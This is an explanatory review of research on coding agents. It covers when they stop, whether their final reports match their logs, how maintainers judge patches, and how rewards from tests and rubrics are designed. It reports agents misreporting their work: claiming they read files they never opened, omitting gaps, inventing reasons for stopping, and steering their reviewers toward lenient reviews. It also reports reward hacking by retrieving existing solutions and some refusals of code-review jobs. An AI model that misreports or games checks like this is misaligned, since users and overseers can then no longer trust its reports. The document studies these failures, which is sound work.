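An agent might stop because its context window is filling up, or because it loses track of requirements in a long record. Both explanations seem unlikely for GPT 5.4, whose median run had only 17 commands, and more plausible for Sonnet 4.6, whose runs were about fifty times longer. Anthropic gave Opus 5 up to a million tokens per session, and the sessions varied in length, so at least some ended well short of the limit.

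Training might also teach models to finish quickly, perhaps because developers want to save computing time or because they reward results that arrive within a fixed budget. This is plausible because stop distillation showed that training can change when an agent stops on bug fixes. OpenAI's three models averaged 15 to 18 calls per program, while the Claude and Gemini models averaged 89 to 475. That difference fits this explanation, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI's models doing more work in each call. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model with and without a reward for short runs and then compared when the two versions submit a whole program.

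A richer harness than mini-SWE-agent might have kept the agents working. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, because it compares harnesses using the same model. Its main harness separates the workers, which write the code, from a controller, which decides what to do next. After each batch of work, the controller updates a short account of progress, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, then assigns one or ends the run. The comparison version, "direct control", used the same workers but made each decision in a single step, based on the full history. Both could make up to 1,200 model calls.

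With GPT-5.5, the average share of ProgramBench tests passed was 58.0% in Codex, 63.7% under direct control and 71.5% with the separate controller. With Opus 4.8, it was 65.5% in Claude Code and 67.2% with the controller. The harness therefore made a large difference for one model and a small one for the other. A minimal harness can't be the main cause of incomplete programs, because Codex and Claude Code are full commercial products and more than a third of the tests still failed in both. (Anthropic reports a higher score for Opus 4.8, but on a reduced set of programs.)

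The gain from the controller is harder to attribute because, as Dahal and colleagues point out, their comparison does not separate the effects of the staged decisions, the shorter account of progress and the access to stored work. The controller may have made better decisions about when to stop, or it may only have chosen better work to do before stopping.

Finally, the agents may have stopped because they could not do any better, in which case more time would not have helped. Some of the May results support this. Programs that were hard for one model tended to be hard for all of them, and no model succeeded on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

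But lack of skill doesn't account for all of the missing work. When Yang and colleagues made agents use a different programming language from the original's, the scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, so their own choice of language had apparently lowered their scores. The sessions that Anthropic ran are stronger evidence. Opus 5 failed 17% of the tests after its first session and 7% after its fifth. It fixed well over half of the remaining failures with no new information about the hidden tests, so it was already able to do that work when the first session ended.

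Each new session gave the agent an empty context window and also made it continue, so the result does not show which of the two helped. The long context may have been holding the agent back, or the agent may have stopped when it could still have made progress in its existing context. Researchers could test this by making half of the agents continue in the same context and the other half in an empty one, with equal budgets.

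## What agents say they finished, compared with the record

An agent that stops early does less harm if it reports what is missing. The club's secretary can ask for the cancellation email if the agent says it has not built it. If the agent says that everything is in place, she may not discover the gap until a member turns up for a booking she has cancelled. Researchers can compare an agent's final report with the log of its run to get evidence about its judgement, even when nobody can test whether the product is complete.

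### How an audit works

The harness can log every tool the agent used and every result it got back. An auditor takes a statement from the agent's final report, works out what the log should contain if the statement is true, and looks for it. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. This was an overclaim, a report of work or completeness that the agent's record contradicts.

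An auditor can establish that the agent left 69 of the 80 files unopened without knowing why it reported otherwise. The agent may have lied, guessed or lost track. Calling the report a lie would require evidence that the agent believed something different from what it reported, and a list of commands and outputs does not settle that. The audit also does not measure the quality of the work, since an agent could open all 80 files, report this truthfully and still miss every fault.

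Audits work best on statements about actions, such as "I ran the tests", which an auditor can check against the log. No single log entry can confirm that "the booking app is finished", so the auditor has to break that claim into parts and decide what each part requires.

### Twelve models reviewing files

Several earlier experiments gave agents impossible tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, an agent with a broken download tool might invent the file's contents, save them and report success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents also overclaim when nothing stops them from doing the work. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release and checking 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off.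 The files for each job fit within the commercial models' context windows, and the prompt asked the agent to report the scope of its review.

A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool's output, which is a generous standard. For each review that left files unread, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of files it had read. The judge recorded an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read files it never opened, and an omission if the agent did neither. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome.

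| Model | Runs | Read every file | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
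| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has fewer runs because it refused the three jobs that involved code.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good reviewer might search some files for known problems instead of reading them. But 80.4% of these incomplete reviews were misleading, with 52.8% explicitly overstating what the agent had done and 27.5% not mentioning the gap.

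In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement in a report may be true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. In other runs, agents reported their coverage accurately. Claude Opus 5 told one user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the largest group it had not read.

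The ranking of models depends on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made an explicit overclaim in only eight runs, compared with 36 for Opus 5. With omissions included, Grok misled the user in 62 runs and Opus 5 still in 36. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess every incomplete review eight times. It gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge's task was fairly simple because the program had already established which files the agent read.

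### What false claims hide

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as full card numbers stored in a billing service. Agents that explicitly claimed to have read more than they had missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that read every file. Agents that didn't mention what they had left unread missed 42.0%.

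Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when the relevant lines had all appeared in a tool's output and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The difference comes largely from what agents read, and the overclaim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

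Even the agents that read every file missed about a third of the defects, though seeing one line of a file could count as reading it. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof, described the faulty step as if the missing condition were there, and said it had checked the argument line by line. An audit of files read would not catch the problem with that report, because the log would show that the agent had opened the file.

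### Dividing the work among subagents

An agent can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model instances that report back to it. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 more times, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the other half.

Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the number in which the agent admitted the review was incomplete fell from 66 to 12. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because many more reviews were complete.

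One possible reason is that the main agent sees its subagents' summaries but not necessarily everything they did. If a subagent skips six files and reports that its share is done, the main agent may have no sign that work is missing. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment did not test this explanation, which cannot account for the misleading reports from agents that worked alone.

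These rates should not be applied to agents' reports in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs, and made them long and intricate partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. A review also has a clearer scope than a new product, because a program can count the files.

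### Reports from real coding sessions

Logs from everyday work don't rely on artificial tasks, but they give researchers less control over what they can check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. The study includes only episodes a developer objected to, so it misses false reports that nobody noticed.

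About a quarter of the sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of logs that developers agreed to share. It divides users' objections into corrections, where the user adds missing information or redirects the agent; rejections, where the user undoes or refuses its work; and failure reports, where the user says the result is broken or wrong. Only some of these objections show that the agent falsely claimed to be finished. A correction may just mean that the original request was unclear, but a failure report straight after the agent claims success suggests that the claim was wrong.

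Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat to study what agents get wrong in their reports and how often. To estimate how often, they took one report from each of a random sample of sessions, leaving 435 after exclusions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They did not call a claim unfaithful only because a test was missing, and they left it unresolved if the record could not settle it.

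Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. This standard is broader than OverclaimBench's because it covers wrong explanations and wrong counts as well as claims about completeness. Some of these errors would matter little to a user, but the figure also leaves out any unresolved claims that were false. The sample comes from developers who chose to publish their sessions, and abandoned work may be missing from it.

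To study the types of error, Yang, He and colleagues used a different sample, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, in one of three ways:

- **A required part was missing (110 claims).** An agent asked to add a dropdown menu changed one form and reported that all the changes were in place. The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.
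- **The result failed under some condition (71 claims).** An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page always requested 100, so the new default had no effect.
- **A real but partial check stood in for the whole (56 claims).** A plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that it should start normally, and it hung on the next attempt.

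In the remaining claims, agents misreported what a check had shown, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unsupported technical explanation. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had run on the previous version.

In all three examples of overstated success, the agent had done real work, and some of the claims came after checks that had passed. As with the booking app's overlap test, the checks covered less than the agent claimed. The proportions include only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may differ for errors that nobody caught.

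After a user challenged a false report, correcting the error took a median of three more user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The false reports may not explain the whole difference, because broken software would annoy users even if the agent had described it accurately.

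### Accurate reports of poor products

An agent can also report its work accurately and still deliver something unfinished. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. Each coding agent had a written requirement and a few example cases to try. The researchers then ran the agent it built on hidden cases that tested other parts of the same requirement.

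Wang and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the record. When agents built a product from nothing, six of 42 reports contradicted the record. When they tried to improve an existing product, three of 19 did. In all nine cases, the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new products, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, the agent said its research tool was complete and every citation resolved to a source. One round earlier, it had received feedback showing scores of 5 out of 100 on both example cases and no matching citations.

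These rates are lower than in the other two studies, but Wang and colleagues did not count a report as false merely because the product later failed the hidden cases. In the tasks that started from nothing, 23 agents claimed completion, and the record contradicted six of them. Only three of the 50 products scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 14 of the 17 agents whose records did not contradict them had claimed completion of a product that scored 50 or less.

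Eleven agents scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, so success on the examples may have misled them. They could have written more tests from the requirement, which stated what the hidden cases would check. Some agents therefore lacked evidence that the product was incomplete because they had not looked for it. An audit of the final report cannot detect this error, which may be the most important one for an agent deciding when to stop.

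### Apparent success seeking

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that much of this behaviour comes from a general tendency to make work look successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks models learn this tendency in training because developers reward work that seems good to a grader. When a task is hard to check, a model can earn that reward by skipping a difficult part and not mentioning it. He doubts that this is a deliberate plan, and suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning.

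His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large, difficult tasks that he left agents to do alone. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to let the program be interrupted at certain points. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the agent said it had kept the old versions to preserve compatibility.

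In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and saw errors showing that the script had failed, but still reported that the task was done. Agents also invented reasons for stopping, such as time limits. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window filled up, so Greenblatt suspects that some early stops come from a learned habit of avoiding that limit.

When he asked an agent directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. He takes this to mean that the agent may have known "at some level" that work was missing, but he is unsure whether it could access that knowledge when it wrote the report.

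Greenblatt found that having a separate model instance review the work helped, but worker agents sometimes gave their reviewers instructions that led to lenient reviews. Reviewers could also believe a misleading write-up, and they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. He estimated that measures tailored to his own tasks solved about 80% of one part of the problem and about 50% of another.

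Greenblatt put the chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would almost disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models of April 2026. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. He was also more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

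Greenblatt's experience alone cannot show how common the behaviour is, and he acknowledges that his unusual tasks probably made it more frequent. But OverclaimBench found similar behaviour in newer models from several companies, under controlled conditions. The theory that training causes the behaviour has less support. Smyth and colleagues find the theory plausible but did not train any models to test it.

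### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card by the firm Digital Applied (2026). Sonnet 4.6's rate is consistent with Greenblatt's complaints about models of that generation, and he forecast this kind of improvement.

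The same model, Fable 5, did much worse on OverclaimBench, where it misled the user in 40 of its 100 runs, and in three-quarters of the runs where it left files unread. The two results need not conflict, because a model could learn to summarise its code changes honestly and still exaggerate how many files it had read. Greenblatt finds that misleading reports are most common near the limit of what a model can do. A fixed set of tests therefore reveals less as models improve, which is another reason to be cautious about companies' figures. Companies also work to improve the scores they publish, so those scores may rise faster than honesty on other tasks.

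OpenAI's experience suggests that a fix for false claims in one situation may not work in another. Nolan reports that in 2025 the company acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced false claims from its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so training on impossible tasks might not have taught the models what to report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model that OverclaimBench did not include, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

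Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows instructions to lie. This is a different fault from falsely claiming, without being told to, that work is finished.

### Not knowing and not saying

An agent might falsely claim that it finished because it doesn't know that work is missing, or because it knows and doesn't say so. Audits can distinguish some cases of ignorance from the rest. If nothing in the record shows that work is missing, as with most of the completion claims in AgentSWE, the agent may have had no reason to doubt its report. But an agent whose record shows that it opened only one of 240 files had enough information to know that its work was incomplete.

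An agent has the record of its work, but a long record contains thousands of lines, and the agent may write its summary from a general impression without counting the files it opened. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the earlier record, with instructions based on the types of error they had found, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. When asked only to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The record therefore usually contained enough evidence to find the errors, but even a strong model missed many of them without guidance. An agent that never goes back over its record could easily miss more.

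Greenblatt's direct question seems to be a better test, but an agent may immediately admit a gap for several reasons. It may have known about the gap all along, or the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the request for the first time. It may also take the question as a hint that something is wrong, and admit to a gap whether or not there is one. Greenblatt noticed a similar effect when he asked agents to look for issues and they assumed there was one. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question after complete and incomplete runs. If agents said "no" equally often in both, their answers would not be evidence of what they knew. In the bug-fix experiments, one model's answer about whether it was ready to submit was not a useful signal for when to stop.

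The strongest evidence that agents knew about a problem and didn't report it comes from cases where the agent had just seen the problem. The agent with the failed setup script had received the script's errors, and the agent with the research tool had received feedback that its citations did not match. Even in these cases, the record proves only that the model received the information, not how it interpreted it.

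A checklist that makes an agent compare its work with the request may help if the agent has not done so, but it helps less if the agent has learned to present work as complete. Greenblatt's harness let his agents stop only after they stated that they had worked through the whole checklist, and sometimes they stated this when they had not.

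## How judging quality differs from checking a task

Checking a task means finding out whether something is present and works, while judging quality means deciding how good the result is and whether that is good enough for the people who will use and maintain it. An agent could compare every line of a request with its work, report each gap honestly and still deliver a poor product. On an open-ended brief, an agent has to do both to choose a sensible stopping point.

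### Two ways to cancel a booking

Suppose two agents each build the cancellation feature for the club's app, and both versions pass the same three tests. The tests check that after the secretary cancels a booking, the hour is free again, the member who made the booking gets an email, and no other booking has changed.

In the quick version, the secretary clicks a cross beside a booking and it disappears at once. The email reads "Booking 4127 cancelled". In the careful version, the click opens a box showing the member's name, the room and the time, and she has to confirm. The email repeats those details and gives a phone number. The quick version's code has its own copy of the rule for freeing an hour, while the careful version uses the same function as the rest of the app.

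Most people would probably prefer the careful version, but its confirmation boxes are a nuisance if a pipe bursts and the secretary has to cancel thirty bookings in an evening. Suppose each confirmation takes three seconds, each mistaken cancellation takes ten minutes of phone calls to fix, and the box prevents every mistake. Then the box saves time only if she would otherwise cancel the wrong booking more than once in 200 attempts. Nobody will know that rate until she has used the app for a while.

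A program either passes all its tests or it doesn't, but judging its quality means deciding how much speed, safety and clarity each matter, because improving one can make another worse. There is also no definite point at which a feature is good enough, which is true of the problems Rittel and Webber called "wicked" as well.

Experienced developers might not even agree that the copied rule matters. Verraes (2026), in *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, describes a retreat where about 60 software leaders split over code quality. Some held that tidy code exists to help human readers, and that it no longer matters because agents make changes so easy. Others replied that agents also work better with clear code, that clutter uses up the context window, and that agents imitate the code they find, so bad code leads to more bad code. Verraes favors maintaining quality, partly because a team can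 easily drop its quality checks if they prove unnecessary, whereas repairing years of neglected code takes a lot of work.

The copied rule does no harm when the agent finishes. But if the club later decides that a cancelled hour should go to the next person on a waiting list, a developer or agent has to change every copy of the rule, and may miss one. Hidden tests normally score the program as it is now, so they don't measure how easy it will be to change later. Gorinova and colleagues make the same point about choice of abstractions and fit with a project's architecture, and note that an agent can pass every test while leaving the codebase worse.

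### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers of open-source projects regularly make judgements of this kind when they decide which changes to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches for tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The patches were written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, drawn from three projects. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR compared the maintainers' verdicts with the test results.

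The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes, giving the main reason for any request. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR used that 68% as the human baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

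The adjustment is reasonable but incomplete, because it accounts for reviewers who reject good patches but not for those who accept poor ones. It also treats every rejection of a merged human patch as noise, although some of those patches may have had real faults.

The maintainers seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mostly about how good a patch must be to merge. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of those patches at least 80% of the way there. This difference in standards can't explain the models' lower scores, because the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests when METR counted a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there.

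Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug. Better tests might have caught many of these functional faults. So the study shows that tests miss much of what maintainers care about, but it doesn't show how much of that is a matter of judgement.

The comparison also favored the human patches, which had already been reviewed and revised, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Some agents may have been able to follow the project's conventions but stopped without checking what they were.

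The study improved on a smaller one from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. The earlier tasks were much harder, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer sample. Earlier in 2025, METR had found that AI slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR now says that result is slightly less surprising, given the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments.

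Models have improved considerably since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half is probably out of date. It is unclear whether the gap itself is closing. In METR's data, scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the estimate was uncertain and shrank when METR included only the best model of each period. Acceptance rates on real projects are also lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite rates of 35% to 64% for agents' pull requests, against benchmark scores above 70%, though maintainers can reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality.

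### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, where the standard is what a manager would accept from an employee. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, which was published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt, with no human help.

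Epoch AI scored the results with rubrics, which split a judgement of quality into criteria that a grader can mark separately. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A rubric score can also rise because a model meets more of the easier criteria, while the hardest part of the job remains undone.

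In two of their examples, an agent had the relevant evidence but misjudged what it meant. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one.

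*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks.

In the research tasks, Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Like overconfidence, either tendency could cause an agent to stop early even if it was able to improve the work. The preference for its own output would also distort any later comparison between its draft and a better one.

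Few of these tasks involved building software, and the criteria came from a single employer. A client who wanted a quick draft might have accepted some of the work. But for jobs with no hidden tests, this is about as close as an experiment can come to testing whether a paying client would accept the result.

### Experts and models comparing web apps

A more direct way to test judgement is to give people and models the same finished products and compare their verdicts. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *WebDevJudge* with 654 pairs of web pages and apps. Each pair came from two models answering the same request, such as one for a book review page. Experts decided which product in each pair was better or called it a tie. The table shows how often other judges agreed with those decisions.

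| Judge | Compared both versions at once | Scored each version separately |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 50.3% |
| Agent that tried each version in a browser | not tested | 60.6% |

The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the experts' decisions about 70% of the time, while other human experts matched them about 85% of the time. Always choosing the second version would have matched them 42% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between a constant guess and human performance. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

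The right-hand column matters more for stopping, because an agent deciding whether to end its run usually has only one product to score. Every model in the table did worse when it scored the versions separately. Some of that drop comes from the method, since small errors in two separate scores can reverse their order. But the result suggests that a model can be fairly good at choosing the better of two apps and still be poor at scoring one app on its own.

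People have a similar weakness. When two experts compared 100 pairs without a rubric, they agreed only 65% of the time, but 91% of the time when ties were left out. They mostly agreed about which version was better but disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to count. This resembles the maintainers' verdicts on human patches, and it makes it harder to agree on when to stop.

Li and colleagues reduced this disagreement with rubrics that broke each request into yes-or-no questions about what the user wanted, how the page looked and how it behaved. Using these rubrics, two experts agreed on 92% of 50 pairs, ties included. Rubrics written by a model worked almost as well as those written by people. Models gained little from such guidance when they compared two versions.

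Higher agreement does not prove the experts were right, because two people who follow the same list will tend to agree whether or not it covers what matters. Each pair also came with the preference of the user who made the request. Without a rubric, the experts matched that preference only 53% of the time, or 77% excluding ties. Li and colleagues attribute the users' choices partly to subjective bias, but for the club's app, the secretary's subjective preference is a large part of what "good" means.

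The models sometimes treated a harmless difference, such as different wording in a title, as a missing feature. When they read only the code, they credited pages with features that didn't work. The agent that used a browser sometimes gave no credit for a working feature because it failed to operate it. An agent reviewing its own app could make the same mistakes, and so stop too early or keep repairing something that already worked.

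### Rewards from tests

Developers might train models to judge better. Much of the training for coding agents uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model, often called a verifier, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so what the model learns depends on how the verifier scores its attempts.

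For bug fixes, an attempt usually earns a reward if it passes the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, describes how to produce such tasks in bulk from GitHub pull requests, in a form similar to those in SWE-bench.

This reward can reinforce faults when a faulty patch passes the tests, and discourage valid solutions when overly strict tests reject a good patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also describes the problem of overly strict tests. The Qwen Team therefore built a model judge to filter out bad tasks. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the judge scored about 91 out of 100 at recognising clear instructions and about 81 at deciding whether the tests matched them.

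A model can also learn to pass tests by cheating, which is called reward hacking. The Qwen Team found that one model had retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so a reward based only on tests would encourage this behaviour. With a filter and a monitor for such behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

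Tests need careful design to be hard to cheat. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend their own code, includes a task to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. Some of the test programs must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors and runs every program to the end can't pass. When the task is to upgrade a system, the benchmark's verifier gets the version number from the running system, not from a configuration file that the agent could have edited.

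Both cancellation features pass even when the tests are sound, so they earn the same reward, and training does not favour the one that protects the secretary from mistakes. A model trained this way could become very good at making tests pass without learning anything about what to do next.

### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric can distinguish between the two versions. In the simplest form, a judge gives each criterion a grade g between 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum:

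R = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The weights w add up to 1. Suppose the criteria are correct behaviour (weight 0.5), protection from mistakes (0.2), speed of use (0.2) and a clear email (0.1). The quick version might get grades of 1, 0.2, 1 and 0.3, in that order, for a reward of 0.77. The careful version might get 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.90, so training on this reward would favour the careful version.

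If the weight for speed rises to 0.35 and the weight for protection falls to 0.05, the quick version wins by 0.89 to 0.83. Whoever wrote the weights therefore chose between speed and protection in advance. Someone would also have to set a passing score before an agent could use the rubric to decide when to stop.

A weighted sum can also hide a serious failure. A booking app that looks good but accepts overlapping bookings could score well on every criterion but one. A careful designer would make that criterion compulsory, which amounts to putting a test inside the rubric. Epoch AI's results show that a model can meet most of the criteria and still produce work that nobody would accept.

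The Qwen Team judged web pages using rubrics that covered function, appearance, layout and ease of use. When a judge only read the code, models in training could raise their scores by writing more of it. A judge that tried the page in a live browser was harder to game in this way. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an agent with a browser agreed with experts no more often than the best models that read the code. These results can both hold because a judge can become harder to game without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary pages with an older agent, while the Qwen Team tested resistance to gaming during training.

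Writing the criteria is also hard for a model. *Veritas* (2026), which tests a harness for generating verifiers, points out that whoever writes a verifier has to anticipate attempts that don't exist yet. The task may also leave out some requirements. In one example, the task is to refund a customer, but company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation first and report afterwards. The harness's verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions. In training, such errors would push a model towards the solutions that the verifier's author expected.

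### The trade-off between cost, intent and resistance to gaming

*The Verification Horizon* gives a general account of these difficulties, arguing that a reward for coding agents should be scalable, faithful, and robust. A scalable reward is easy enough to produce in the quantities training needs. A faithful reward reflects as much as possible of what the user wants. A robust reward stays accurate on unusual work and against a model that is learning to exploit it. Most existing rewards have only two of these properties.

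| Source of the reward | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Only to a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen Team adds that the problem gets worse as models improve. A judge that guides a weak model well may stop being useful once the model has met all the judge's criteria or found a way around them. The developers then have to improve the judge, until the model meets or gets around the new criteria too. The team concludes that no fixed reward will stay effective and that the verifier has to develop along with the model.

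*Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models to verify code, supports the warning about model judges. It cites research in which such judges became unreliable on unfamiliar material and under prompts designed to mislead them. The table's other entries are too generous, though. The table calls model judges faithful, which seems right if that means they can consider appearance and ease of use as well as test results, but the comparisons of web pages show that their verdicts can be inaccurate. Human experts are not a perfectly reliable standard either, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged.

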